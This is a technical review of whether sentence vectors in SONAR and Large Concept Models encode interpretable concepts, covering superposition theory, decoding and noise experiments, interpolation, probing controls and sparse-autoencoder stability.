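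In the table of false alarms, raising $k$ from 10 to 20 active features increased the expected number from 0.2 to about 170. *The Ball and the Box* (2026), a theoretical study of computing with superposed features, finds that the number of features a layer can tolerate is exponential in $d/k$ when $d$ is large enough relative to $k$. Doubling $k$ at a fixed width then reduces the capacity to its square root, for example from a million features to a thousand. These results are asymptotic and shouldn't be read as estimates for SONAR, but they also suggest that mixing gets worse as $k$ grows. A coarser level may therefore have more mixing per vector than a finer one, even though its unit sounds closer to a human idea.

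A designer can get around this by making the sentence vectors wider. An encoder can also drop details that its training target doesn't need, or use one feature for a common combination, such as praise for a person. Token vectors in ordinary transformers can also hold information about more than their own token. In Llama, the state at a single line break was enough to predict the gist of the next paragraph, so the real difference in active features could be much smaller than a factor of 19. Theory can support the claim that coarser units increase the pressure towards superposition, other things being equal, but we would need measurements to know by how much.

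### Recovering the directions

One could reply that auditors need only meaningful directions, not meaningful coordinates, and much of the theory supports this. Changing coordinates by $R$ moves the direction for niceness but does not destroy it. If a probe measures niceness as $v \cdot h$, a probe with the vector $(R^{-1})^\top v$ gives exactly the same number on $Rh$. Superposition does not rule out recovering these directions either, provided few features are active at a time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, credits the toy models with prompting efforts to find such directions in real networks using sparse dictionaries.

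An auditor, unlike a toy model's designer, does not know the directions in advance. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions under which the data determine them. Suppose every vector is a sum of at most $K$ features from one dictionary, and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Efficiency here means the trade-off between a dictionary's size and the number of features it uses per input. Any other equally efficient dictionary then either matches the original or needs at least $2K$ features to describe some input. This is a good reason to think that a sparse description need not be an arbitrary choice among many.

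Trained networks may not meet these conditions. Features that nearly always occur together in text, perhaps niceness and kindness, may be hard to tell apart. Some concepts may not have a single direction. Shi and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues, who found days and months arranged in circles in two-dimensional parts of a language model's vector space. Swapping the contents of these parts changed the model's answers to simple date questions. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) extends the theory to concepts that occupy curves or several dimensions, for which an auditor must recover a shape as well as a direction.

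A concept's vector also changes with context. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured how the vectors for about 1,000 words moved when the prompt changed, for example from naming a concept to asking about the feelings it evokes. No single direction accounted for more than 15% of the variation in this movement. The relations among the concepts were similar across models, even by a measure that ignores rotation. This is evidence that the models organise concepts in similar ways, but not that each concept has a fixed vector an auditor could look up.

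Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder has found the network's own features. Shi and colleagues cite a test in which Korznikov and colleagues kept an autoencoder's directions close to their random starting values. The autoencoder still scored nearly as well as a fully trained one on several standard evaluations, so it is important to check whether dictionaries for sentence vectors are stable across training runs. A recovered direction may also mean nothing to people. Elhage and colleagues avoid defining features as human concepts, because a model of protein folding might use a chemical structure that nobody yet understands.

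Theory alone cannot establish how many features a given model stores. The capacity results give the number that could fit under stated assumptions, but a trained model may use only a small part of that capacity. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. It also argues that superposition depends on what the architecture permits and is not inevitable.

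Theory also cannot show which features a model uses. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Hänni and colleagues that a suitable random layer, with no training, makes every pair of features readable as a combination. A linear probe for "nice and tall" could therefore succeed on such a layer even though nothing in the network had learned to use that combination. Finding out which features a model uses calls for interventions, such as feature ablations in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, rather than probes. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, argue that interference also affects the connections between features, which they consider a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, as opposed to on one example.

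## Decoding and perturbing the sentence vectors of Large Concept Models

Theory limits what a sentence vector could hold, and researchers can use SONAR's decoder to find out what real vectors contain. They can encode a sentence, decode the vector and compare the two texts. They can also change the vector slightly before decoding it, or decode a vector that didn't come from encoding a sentence.

### From text to vectors and back

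Barrault and colleagues compared two ways of splitting text into sentences for the Large Concept Model, a rule-based splitter and a trained model that predicts sentence boundaries. They judged both by how well SONAR could reconstruct the resulting pieces. Both splitters did better when pieces were capped at 200 characters, and the team chose the trained one with that cap. It cuts longer sentences at the next most probable boundary. A "concept" in this model is therefore sometimes only part of a sentence, and its maximum size depends on what SONAR can reconstruct rather than on where an idea ends.

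SONAR's encoder, a transformer with 24 layers, computes one vector per token and averages them into the sentence vector. The Large Concept Model rescales this vector and maps it linearly to the width of its own transformer. A second linear map converts the transformer's prediction back to SONAR's format. Generation stops when the model predicts a vector close to that of the sentence "End of text." SONAR's encoder and decoder stay frozen while the model trains.

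*How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (2024) extracts states from inside SONAR's encoder. But the encoder is a separate network from the predictor, and SONAR's decoder was not built to decode the predictor's inner layers.

Barrault and colleagues built several kinds of predictor. The simplest, Base-LCM, is trained to minimise squared distance. The diffusion versions start from random noise and clean it up over 40 steps, guided by the earlier sentences, so they can produce different continuations of the same text. The quantised versions build the next vector by adding 64 standard pieces, each chosen from a different list of 8,192.

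### What SONAR's training rewards

The three terms in SONAR's training loss reward different things. Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023), in *SONAR*, give the loss as

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{distance}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{denoising}}.$$

The translation term measures errors in the text that the decoder produces in another language. It rewards keeping the information needed for translation, but it does not force translations of the same sentence to have similar vectors, because a powerful decoder can learn to map distant vectors to the same text.

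The distance term is the squared distance between the vectors of a sentence and its translation. It rewards the network for discarding whatever differs between languages. It would be useless on its own, because the network could reduce it to zero by giving every sentence the same vector.

For the denoising term, the encoder receives a corrupted sentence and the decoder has to restore the original in the same language, which rewards keeping the wording. Duquenne and colleagues gave this term a low weight after finding that larger weights made the vectors depend more on the language of the sentence.

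They measured these effects by training several versions of the network:

| Training terms | Reconstruction (BLEU) | Search errors |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 28.6 | 19.6% |
| Translation and plain copying | 94.6 | 65.7% |
| Translation and denoising (weight 0.1) | 41.6 | 26.2% |
| Translation and distance | 27.2 | 14.3% |
| All three, as in SONAR | 32.4 | 15.2% |

BLEU measures the overlap in short word sequences between two texts on a scale from 0 to 100. In the search test, the network must match each sentence to its English translation by finding the nearest vector. The candidates include decoys with a changed name, number or causal relation. Both columns are averages over 200 languages.

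The version trained on plain copying stores sentences almost word for word in a vector of the same size as SONAR's, yet a search for the nearest English vector returns the wrong sentence about two-thirds of the time. A sentence level can therefore reconstruct sentences very well without placing them by meaning across languages. The rearranged vector spaces discussed earlier showed that this was possible in principle, and this version is a trained network in which it happens.

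The denoising results show the trade-off between exact detail and abstraction. Adding denoising to translation improved reconstruction by 13 points but raised search errors from 19.6% to 26.2%. SONAR's final mixture favours meaning, and it made fewer than half as many search errors as two earlier encoders, LaBSE and LASER3 (about 36% each). This is good evidence that SONAR's vectors reflect what translations have in common. But this results from the choice of training terms rather than from having a sentence level, since the copying version had one too.

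### How much of a sentence comes back

On English text, SONAR reconstructs much more than the 200-language average suggests. Barrault and colleagues compared the base decoder with one they had trained further on vectors with added noise:

| Source of sentences | Base decoder (BLEU) | Noise-trained decoder (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Flores (translation benchmark) | 79.5 | 88.0 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 75.9 | 87.6 |
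| Project Gutenberg (books) | 70.5 | 85.6 |
| C4 (web pages) | 75.7 | 87.5 |

Scores this high mean that the decoded sentences keep most of the original wording. A vector that held only a sentence's meaning would often decode to a paraphrase that shares few word sequences with the original, so SONAR vectors must encode wording as well as meaning.

In an example from Duquenne and colleagues, the decoder reconstructed a long sentence about a Dr Ehud Ur of Dalhousie University. It reproduced all the names correctly but changed "cautioned" to "warned" and "early days" to "early stages". The researchers caution that a decoder can also fill in details from the language patterns it has learned. It might predict "Nova Scotia" after "Halifax", for instance, but it could hardly predict the professor's name. Unpredictable details are therefore the best evidence that the information came from the vector.

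Missing details are harder to interpret, because a word that doesn't appear in the decoded text may still be in the vector. Duquenne and colleagues froze the encoder and trained the decoder on points between the vectors of a sentence and its translation. The average reconstruction score rose from 32.4 to 41.7, although the vectors had not changed. The new decoder may have become better at guessing, but it probably also recovered information that the earlier one had missed.

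SONAR vectors also preserve style. Shardlow (2025), in *Text Simplification with Sentence Embeddings*, used SONAR to encode and decode 2,000 sentences and simplified versions of them. On a readability formula, the originals averaged US school grade 11.3 and the simplified versions 8.5. After decoding, the averages were 11.2 and 8.5. If the vectors held only the meaning that the two versions share, this difference in difficulty should have disappeared.

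Shardlow then tried to change style without changing meaning by training a small network to turn the vector of a complex sentence into the vector of its simplified version. On new sentences, the decoded output averaged a reading level of grade 8.3, close to the 8.2 of simplifications written by people. But it scored 0.59 on a learned measure of similarity to those simplifications, while the language model GPT-3.5 scored 0.73. The network made the sentences easier to read but probably lost some of their content. Because the network was nonlinear, its partial success does not show that SONAR has a direction for simplicity.

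The quantised models provide a rough check on whether sentences are made of reusable parts. Barrault and colleagues learned the 64 lists of vectors by clustering 15 million English sentences. The first list gives a coarse approximation to a sentence vector, and each later list adds a correction. The reconstruction score rose steadily as they used more lists, but with all 64 it reached only about 70% of the score for the original vectors.

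Choosing one of 8,192 entries takes 13 bits, so 64 choices take 832 bits, while listing the tokens of an average sentence takes about 300. This method did not find a compact vocabulary of concepts that combine into sentences. A better method might, since clustering finds typical vectors rather than meaningful directions, and BLEU penalises good paraphrases. Barrault and colleagues also point out that SONAR was not trained to produce vectors that are easy to quantise.

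### Adding noise

A predictor will never output exactly the right vector, so it matters how much error the decoder can tolerate. Barrault and colleagues measured this with a quantity they call *fragility*. Let $x$ be the vector of a text $w$, rescaled so that its coordinates have similar ranges. They mix it with a vector $\epsilon$ of random noise:

$$x_{\alpha,\epsilon} = \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{\alpha}\,\epsilon.$$

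With $\alpha = 0.1$, this multiplies the original vector by 0.95 and the noise by 0.32. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it multiplies both by 0.71. They then undo the rescaling, decode the result into a text $w_{\alpha,\epsilon}$ and compare it with the original. Fragility is the average similarity with its sign reversed:

$$\text{fragility}(w) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\alpha,\epsilon}\big[\text{score}(w, w_{\alpha,\epsilon})\big].$$

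A text is more fragile the less of it survives the noise. The score comparing the original text with the text decoded after adding noise is either BLEU or the cosine similarity between their vectors in an encoder unrelated to SONAR. The test covered 50 million fragments at nine noise levels, from $\alpha = 0.1$ to $0.9$.

BLEU fell faster than cosine similarity as the noise increased, so the exact wording was lost before the general topic or meaning. This suggests that points near a sentence's vector often decode to related sentences, as they should in a space organised by meaning.

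But cosine similarity can miss important changes. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) changed "may be available" to "may not be available" in a long sentence about funding. The SONAR vectors of the two sentences had a cosine similarity of 0.98. Changing the phrase to "may very well be available" gave 0.96, so the sentence with the opposite meaning was closer to the original. This was a single example using SONAR's own vectors, but Kersting and colleagues describe the problem as well known for cosine similarity in general.

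Without noise, long sentences were reconstructed only 1–2% worse than short ones, but noise damaged them much more. A long sentence apparently fits into the vector but leaves less margin for error. The theory of superposition would predict this if longer sentences have more active features. But there are simpler explanations. A longer sentence has more words to get wrong, and SONAR was trained mostly on short sentences.

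Splitting long sentences does not always solve the problem, because a cut in the wrong place can produce shorter but more fragile fragments. Barrault and colleagues also concede that when a sentence contains several concepts, finer splitting won't necessarily separate them. They see this as a limit of representing each sentence by one fixed-size vector, and suggest either better splitting or several vectors per sentence.

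The most fragile 5% of texts were typically links, references, unique identifiers, numbers and text that mixes languages. Barrault and colleagues suspect that SONAR was not trained on such material or that its tokenizer handles it badly. Predictability may also matter. If noise obscures part of a familiar phrase, the decoder can fill it in from the remaining words, but it can't work out a missing digit of an identifier from the other digits. Short technical phrases were also more fragile than everyday phrases of the same length, which fits this explanation.

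Fragility also depends on the decoder. For the same vectors, both similarity scores fell much more slowly with the noise-trained decoder. A low fragility score may therefore mean that the vector stores a sentence robustly, or that the decoder is good at recovering the sentence from a perturbed vector.

Kersting and colleagues added a small amount of noise to the vector of a sentence that estimated costs at $29 million, with a range of $7.7 to $87 million. In all ten attempts, the decoder kept the $29 million and the general meaning but got the range wrong, producing ranges such as $77–$87 million and $7,700 to $8,700. The researchers do not show the decoded sentence without noise, so some of the error may come from SONAR itself.

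The noise vectors had a length of about 0.03. If both papers measure distance in the same units, Base-LCM's predictions on C4 are at least six times that distance from the true next vector. Much of that distance comes from uncertainty about what the next sentence will say, but the comparison shows roughly how precise a prediction would have to be to get the figures right.

### Points between sentences

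If SONAR arranges sentences by meaning, a point between two sentences might decode to something intermediate. Kersting and colleagues tested this on a few pairs of short sentences by moving along the straight line from one vector to the other:

$$z = (1-t)\,x + t\,y, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The decoder produced "I like to walk in the park" from the midpoint between the vectors for "I like to run in the park" and "I like to walk in the library". In another pair, one sentence described a restaurant with terrible food and slow service, and the other described one with excellent food and prompt service. The midpoint decoded to a description of excellent food and slow service. Three-quarters of the way to the second sentence, the decoded text described quick service too.

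These results are favourable because the midpoints are grammatical and combine elements of the two originals into a new sentence. Food quality and speed of service changed at different points, but this does not show that they have separate directions. Everything that differs between the two vectors changes at the same rate along a straight line. The decoder has to choose between whole words, and it may switch from "terrible" to "excellent" earlier than from "slow" to "prompt". To test for separate directions, one would have to change the food quality and check that the speed of service stayed the same.

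SONAR's decoder may also have had an advantage, because the further training that Duquenne and colleagues describe used points between the vectors of sentences and their translations. Although the sentences in each pair had the same meaning, this training could have made the decoder better at producing fluent text from intermediate points in general.

Kersting and colleagues also tried one pair of long sentences, one about a journey that succeeded because of careful planning and the other about a journey that failed because of poor preparation. This time they started at the midpoint between the two sentence vectors and moved in a random direction by half the distance between them. The decoded text described a "pernicious intercontinental journey" with obstacles that were "consequently timeless". They count this as a similar success, but the sentence makes little sense.

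The point was not really between the two sentences, however. In 1,024 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the line joining them. If the vectors are a distance $d$ apart, the new point is therefore about

$$\sqrt{(d/2)^2 + (d/2)^2} \approx 0.71\,d$$

from each of them, compared with $0.5\,d$ at the midpoint. The poor result could come from the length of the sentences, the greater distance or the random direction. With so few examples and no scores, these experiments show that sensible blends are possible but not how common they are. They also apply only to the original SONAR. Kersting and colleagues cite a newer version, OmniSONAR (2026), whose vectors may behave differently.

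### Why the closest prediction can be a bad sentence

Training Base-LCM to minimize squared error assumes that every point between sentence vectors is meaningful. Suppose a story could continue in two equally likely ways, whose vectors are a distance $d$ apart. If the model predicts one of them, its squared error is zero half the time and $d^2$ the other half, for an average of $d^2/2$. If it predicts the midpoint, the error is always $(d/2)^2 = d^2/4$, so training favors the midpoint even if it decodes to nonsense.

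The same holds for any number of continuations. If $x$ is the true next vector and $\mu$ is the average over all possible ones, then the expected error of a prediction $v$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\|v - x\|^2 = \|v-\mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|x-\mu\|^2.$$

The second term doesn't depend on the prediction, so the best choice is always $v = \mu$.

Barrault and colleagues compared predictors with about 1.6 billion parameters each. Their results on C4 fit this explanation:

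| Model | Distance from true vector | Distance after decoding and re-encoding | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-LCM | 0.204 | 0.261 | −0.105 |
| One-Tower diffusion | 0.279 | 0.273 | 1.110 |
| Two-Tower diffusion | 0.265 | 0.261 | 1.134 |

Mutual information here measures how much the previous ten sentences raise the probability GPT-2 assigns to the predicted sentence. Base-LCM's vectors were closest to the true ones, but its mutual information was slightly negative, so on average its sentences had no useful connection to the text before them.

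Decoding Base-LCM's prediction and encoding the resulting text increases its distance from the true vector from 0.204 to 0.261. The same step hardly changes the diffusion models' distances. This suggests that Base-LCM's predictions often lie away from the vectors of real sentences, and that the decoder turns them into sentences further from the target. Averaging accounts for this pattern well, but Barrault and colleagues propose it as a hypothesis and do not test it directly, for example by checking whether the problem disappears when only one continuation is plausible.

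The effect also appeared in longer text. After further training on stories, Base-LCM scored 0.48 for coherence on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two diffusion models scored 0.97 and 0.94. An ordinary language model of similar size, trained on the same data, scored 0.98.

This is consistent with the interpolation results. "I like to walk in the park" lies between two short sentences with the same structure, whereas Base-LCM has to average over every way a document might continue, including sentences about different things. SONAR's vectors may be meaningful near a sentence but much less so between unrelated sentences. Barrault and colleagues also note that sentences remain discrete even when continuous vectors represent them, which makes diffusion harder for text than for images.

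The diffusion models produce one specific continuation instead of an average, but their predictions tend to stay close to the earlier text. On C4, the predictions resembled the most similar earlier sentence more than twice as strongly as the real next sentence did. Stronger guidance from the context raised their mutual information further, but it also made the predictions more repetitive and moved them farther from the true vector. A high mutual information score can therefore come partly from paraphrasing the context.

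Barrault and colleagues scaled the Two-Tower version up to 7 billion parameters and tested it on summarisation, which should suit a model that works with ideas. On XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries, it scored 23.7 for word overlap with the reference summaries, against 18.2 to 21.2 for three ordinary language models. But an automatic classifier that judges whether a summary captures the main ideas gave it 0.28, against 0.45 to 0.66 for the others. Barrault and colleagues suspect that such classifiers are biased towards the style of ordinary language models, because the reference summaries also scored low, at 0.42. That is still higher than 0.28, so this bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

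### Training on the words again

*SONAR-LLM* replaces the distance loss with one based on the decoded words. If $\hat e$ is the predicted vector, training maximises the probability that SONAR's frozen decoder gives to each true word piece $s_i$, given $\hat e$ and the true pieces before it:

$$L = -\sum_i \log p\big(s_i \mid \hat e,\, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}\big).$$

The midpoint between two continuations no longer has an automatic advantage, because if it decodes to text unrelated to either one, the true words get a low probability and the loss is high.

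The paper compares models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories, with GPT-4o as the judge. The scores for the largest size were:

| Model | Grammar | Creativity | Coherence | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | 9.1 | 6.2 | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| SONAR-LLM | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Diffusion Large Concept Model | 3.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Base-LCM | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

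All three sentence-level models use the same unit and the same encoder, so the sentence level alone cannot explain the large differences between them. The word-level loss helped a great deal, but not enough to match a model with no sentence level. These are small models on simple text, so the gap might change with scale. With 1.3 billion parameters, SONAR-LLM came fairly close to the ordinary model when summarising XSum articles (18.5 against 20.2 for word overlap), but it fell further behind on CNN/DailyMail, where good summaries copy more of the original wording.

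The new loss also changes which vectors count as good predictions. Base-LCM is trained to predict the vector that SONAR's encoder would give the true next sentence, while SONAR-LLM is trained to predict any vector that makes the decoder produce the right words, and many vectors might do that. During training, the decoder also receives the true preceding words, so the vector need not carry anything the decoder can infer from them. A predicted vector could thus decode to the correct sentence and still lie some way from the encoder's vector for that sentence. A direction that a probe finds in the encoder's vectors might not work on SONAR-LLM's predictions, and researchers would have to check this separately.

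Exact numbers remain difficult. In a test that required finding a number in a long text and repeating it, SONAR-LLM was right 21.6% of the time. When the decoder was also trained, accuracy rose to 41%, but the quality of summaries did not improve significantly. Perhaps the predicted vectors already contained some of these numbers in a form the frozen decoder couldn't decode. Or the predictor and decoder may have jointly learned a new way to encode numbers. If so, the model became more accurate by departing from the only vector format that SONAR's original decoder could translate for an auditor.

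## Probing and decomposing sentence vectors for single concepts

Decoded text can't show whether a SONAR vector has a direction for niceness, so researchers have to look for one in the vectors themselves. They can choose a property in advance and train a probe to detect it, or learn a dictionary of directions and then work out what each entry responds to.

### Probing a sentence vector

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) introduced a standard set of ten probing tests for sentence vectors in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, extending earlier work by Shi and colleagues and by Adi and colleagues. Each test has 100,000 training sentences. One test is for the length of the sentence, and another is for whether the subject of its main clause is singular or plural.

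A probe's score on its training sentences doesn't show whether the vectors encode a concept. In a space with 1,024 dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to 1,025 sentences, even a random one (barring coincidences in how the points lie). Researchers therefore score the probe on new sentences, and they also need to know what it would score if the vectors held no information about the labels. One control shuffles the labels among the training sentences, which destroys any link between vector and label. Another replaces the vectors with random ones, so the probe can learn only how common each label is.

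Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, applied controls of this kind to sentence vectors made by averaging GloVe word vectors. GloVe is an older method that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. They also replaced either the direction of each sentence vector or its norm (its distance from zero) with random values. They trained each probe, a small neural network, 50 times and averaged the scores. On their scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

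| Input to the probe | Sentence length | Number of the subject | Two neighbouring words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Intact vectors | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Random norm | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Random direction | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last column is as expected, because swapping two words leaves the average of their vectors unchanged. The middle column is more worrying. The probe does well at telling whether the subject is plural, even though an average of fixed word vectors contains no word order and so mostly can't show which noun is the subject. Conneau and colleagues explain that in 75.9% of their test sentences for this task, the subject's number is also the majority number in the whole sentence, so a probe can do well by estimating whether the sentence contains mostly plural words.

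The controls can't detect this, because the probe has found real information, just not about the property the test is named after. A probe for niceness could fail the same way, by picking up the general tone of a sentence instead of how the sentence describes Dave.

With the direction randomised, the probe for sentence length still scored 0.55, well outside the margin of error, so the norm carries some information about length. This may be because the differences between word vectors cancel out more in a longer average. A property can therefore be partly readable from a vector without lying along any direction in it.

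### Word-level grammar in an average

Modern encoders compute token vectors that depend on context, so averaging them need not discard word order. In *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025) studied the encoders MiniLM, MPNet and multilingual E5. Like SONAR, which the paper did not study, all three average token vectors to produce a sentence vector. Tehenan and colleagues trained probes on the token vectors before averaging, using 20,000 sentences from the Brown corpus of American English.

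Linear probes identified parts of speech in MiniLM with an accuracy of 0.89, and nonlinear probes with an accuracy of 0.94. The nonlinear probes also did modestly better on dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical relation to another word (subject, object and so on). Probes given shuffled inputs stayed near chance on both tasks, as did random predictions. Neither the linear nor the nonlinear probes were good at finding a token's position in the sentence.

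Probes may succeed on parts of speech partly by recognising words. "Technical" is nearly always an adjective, so a probe that identifies the word can get the label right without any representation of grammar. Shuffling doesn't rule this out, because it also breaks the link between a word and its usual label. In their test of verb tense, Conneau and colleagues addressed the problem by ensuring that no target verb form appeared in both the training and test sentences.

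What happens to this grammar when the encoder averages the tokens? For a linear probe with weights $w$ and offset $b$, the answer follows from arithmetic. If the sentence vector $s$ is the average of $T$ token vectors $x_t$, then

$$w \cdot s + b = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(w \cdot x_t + b\big).$$

The direction that marks nouns among the tokens also gives the sentence's average noun score when applied to the sentence vector. So the sentence vector holds a summary of word-level grammar, which reflects how noun-heavy the sentence is but doesn't identify the nouns.

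Tehenan and colleagues then tried to separate the features inside the token vectors. They wrote each token vector as a sum of about five entries from a dictionary $D$, and chose the dictionary to minimise

$$\sum_t \|x_t - Dz_t\|^2 + \lambda\,L\big(f(z_t), y_t\big),$$

where $z_t$ lists the strengths of the entries and the second term measures how badly a predictor $f$ recovers the grammatical labels $y_t$ from those strengths. (The full version has further terms for sparsity and for each word's context-free vector.) A sparse autoencoder has no such labels and must find its entries unaided. The dictionary they analysed most closely, for MiniLM, has only 64 entries.

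Some entries are quite specific. In one, 92% of the label assignments are adjectives that modify nouns, such as "technical" and "major". Another responds mainly to surnames such as "Wheeler" and "Fuller". But these are among the ten most specific entries, and the tenth has only 50% of its assignments in one category, so the other 54 must be at least as mixed. Linear dictionaries of this size predicted parts of speech with an F1 score (which penalises both missed and wrong labels) of up to 0.82, and dependency labels with at most 0.42. They separated parts of speech fairly well, but grammatical relations stayed mixed even though training had rewarded separating them.

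To see what survives the averaging, Tehenan and colleagues gave each entry $d_k$ a contribution to the sentence vector:

$$a_k = \bar z_k\,(d_k \cdot s),$$

where $\bar z_k$ is the entry's average strength over the sentence. Nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed most and punctuation little, which they take as a reflection of semantic importance. That reading is plausible but not the only one. If the dictionary reconstructs $s$ exactly, the contributions add up to $\|s\|^2$, so they divide up the size of the vector. An entry can get a large share because its words are common, whether or not they matter to the meaning.

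Averaging token vectors can also lose track of who did what in a sentence, and no list of contributions would reveal this. Suppose that in "Dave thanked the nurse", Dave's token vector is the sum of a direction for Dave and one for subjects, and the nurse's is the sum of a direction for nurses and one for objects. The average contains all four directions in equal amounts. "The nurse thanked Dave" pairs the directions differently but has the same average. Probes for Dave, for nurses and for subjects would all succeed on these vectors, but none could help an auditor find out who thanked whom. SONAR presumably avoids this by using separate directions for Dave as subject and Dave as object, given how well its decoder reconstructs English sentences, but each direction then stands for a combination of a person and a role rather than a single concept.

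### A coordinate that counts tokens

The clearest single-concept coordinate reported so far in SONAR tracks the length of a text rather than its topic. *SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) searched SONAR's vector space for paraphrases that mislead image-segmentation models. A side analysis in the paper correlated every coordinate with token count across 790 short texts. For coordinate 654, the correlation was −0.956, so a linear fit to token count explains 91% of its variation. Among 100 randomly chosen coordinates, the average absolute correlation was 0.20.

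Picking the best of many coordinates inflates a correlation, but not by nearly this much. With 790 texts, an unrelated coordinate would typically correlate with length at about $1/\sqrt{790} = 0.036$, and the highest correlation among a thousand such coordinates would be perhaps 0.12. The figure of 0.20 for random coordinates is also about seven times the average that chance would produce, so other coordinates probably carry some information about length or about things that vary with it. For instance, the texts include both fragments and full sentences, which differ in style as well as length. Coordinate 654 may therefore mostly represent length without being the only coordinate that carries information about it.

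Zinkovich and colleagues give SONAR's vector size as 768, but *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* gives the released encoder's as 1,024. The 768 is probably a slip, because Zinkovich and colleagues also describe a 24-layer encoder initialised from a translation model with about a billion parameters, which matches the released one. They may still have used a different encoder, so anyone who wants to use coordinate 654 should first repeat the measurement on the released model.

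*The Semantic Bottleneck* (Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) provides independent evidence for the general finding. The researchers wanted to decode sentences from brain recordings by predicting a sentence vector and turning it into text. They worried that a model would learn a sentence's length from the duration of the recording and ignore its meaning, so they measured how strongly length shows up in several vector spaces. The correlation between sentence length and the leading principal components (the directions along which the vectors vary most) was 0.82 for SONAR, and 0.57 and 0.43 for two other encoders, T5 and ADA. They chose ADA, even though SONAR gave the best reconstructions.

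Sentence length is thus one of the main ways SONAR vectors differ. This makes sense, since the decoder must reproduce the sentence and can use the number of tokens to do so. But Zinkovich and colleagues point out that it can make two texts with similar meanings look less similar if one is longer. The length coordinate is also a counterexample to any simple claim that sentence vectors mix all their features together. Training didn't require any feature to line up with a coordinate, but this one did. However, finding a coordinate for length doesn't help us find one for a concept like niceness.

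### Dictionaries learned without labels

A sparse autoencoder could find directions that nobody thought to probe for. Most such work uses token vectors from language models, but researchers have also applied the method to vectors for whole texts. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the vectors of SimLM, an encoder for document search, and used them to interpret search results. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites others who used the entries to control searches or to generate hypotheses about what predicts a label in a dataset.

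*Position* (2025), which favours using these dictionaries to discover unknown concepts, says that the value of an interpretable feature corresponds to the presence or absence of a single concept. By this standard, a successful entry for niceness must respond to sentences about nice people, however they are described, and not to sentences about people who are merely clever. Checking the sentences that activate the entry most strongly tests only part of this, because it misses sentences about nice people to which the entry fails to respond.

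*Position* motivates the method by noting that a single sentence or image often contains very few concepts. This is reasonable for "Dave is nice.", but the vector for a long news sentence may need many active features, and the theory of superposition predicts trouble in that case. The entries may also be closer to words than to ideas. *Latent Terms* (2026) claims in its full title that search encoders contain an easily extracted vocabulary suitable for BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. People could read such a vocabulary, but a list of the terms in a text leaves out who thanked whom.

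Counting the entries that receive a sensible label is also a weak test. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained sparse autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. This network had learned nothing about language, but an automatic labelling method could still assign high-scoring descriptions to the entries, probably because even a random network gives different vectors to different words, so an entry can respond reliably to a particular word or fragment. Researchers who find a high share of interpretable entries in a sentence encoder would need to compare it with the share in an untrained copy.

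### Whether the same entries come back

Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that retraining a sparse autoencoder with a new random seed can change many of its entries. Gerasimov and colleagues examined the problem entry by entry. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the token vectors in layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and varying only the starting values. Each autoencoder had 16,384 entries, of which 64 could be active at a time. They counted an entry as recurring in another run if its cosine similarity to some entry in that run was at least 0.7. This threshold is fairly lenient, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees, but random directions in a space of this size would practically never be that close.

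By this measure, 52% of entries were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%, and the rest fell in between. The stable share dropped sharply in the network with random weights, so stability distinguished the two networks, which automatic labels had not done.

When Gerasimov and colleagues deleted some of the stable entries, the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions worsened much more than when they deleted four times as many unstable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable entries mention fragments of words more often than those of stable entries (39% against 11%) and phrases less often (4% against 32%). About 8% of entries were still unstable after training on ten times as much data.

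Gerasimov and colleagues answer the pessimistic reading by arguing that the unstable entries of different runs occupy much the same region of the vector space. They illustrate how this could happen with artificial 32-dimensional vectors built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in one plane. The other 80 features recurred in almost every run. Those in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, because the autoencoder could describe the plane with different sets of directions and training did little to favor the true ones. Niceness, kindness and generosity might likewise share a small region that each training run divides differently.

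In GPT-2, the region is much bigger than a plane, with the unstable entries spread over the equivalent of roughly 60% of the 768 dimensions. Any two subspaces that large must share more than a hundred dimensions, so some of the overlap is unavoidable. Another test provides better evidence. A classifier trained to recognise unstable entries in one run worked about as well on other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that they have shown one way instability can arise, not that every unstable entry arises this way.

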